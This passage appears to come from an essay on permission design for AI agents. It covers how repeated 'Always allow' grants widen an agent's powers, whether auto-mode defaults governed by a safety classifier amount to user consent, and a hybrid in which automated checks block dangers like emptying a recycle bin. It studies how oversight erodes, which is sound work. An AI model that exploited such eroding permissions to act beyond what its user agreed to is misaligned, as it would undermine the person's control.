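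Standing permissions can also weaken a user's control over time. Wang and colleagues observe that each "Always allow" widens an agent's powers, and they found only two systems that let people narrow them again. ConLeash slows this expansion by making each addition smaller. Regularly showing people a list of everything the agent may do without asking, with a button to remove each item, would address the problem more directly.

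Now that auto mode is the default, someone who has never opened the settings has an agent that asks for permission less often. Her silence doesn't show that she wanted this, just as a pre-ticked box on a cookie banner doesn't show that a visitor wanted tracking. Anthropic notifies users, and they can switch back with a keyboard shortcut. The new default may also protect many of them better than the old prompts did. That is a good reason to choose it, but it doesn't mean they have agreed to whatever the classifier lets through.

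An agent could combine the two approaches by leaving obvious dangers to an automated check and asking the person it works for only what she alone can answer. The owner of the contracts would approve one list of files instead of 23 separate moves to the recycle bin. The check would stop the agent from emptying the bin, and the agent would ask again before touching anything outside the drafts folder. This would take less of her attention, but neither Anthropic's study nor Li and colleagues' tested whether people read prompts more carefully when they see only a few.
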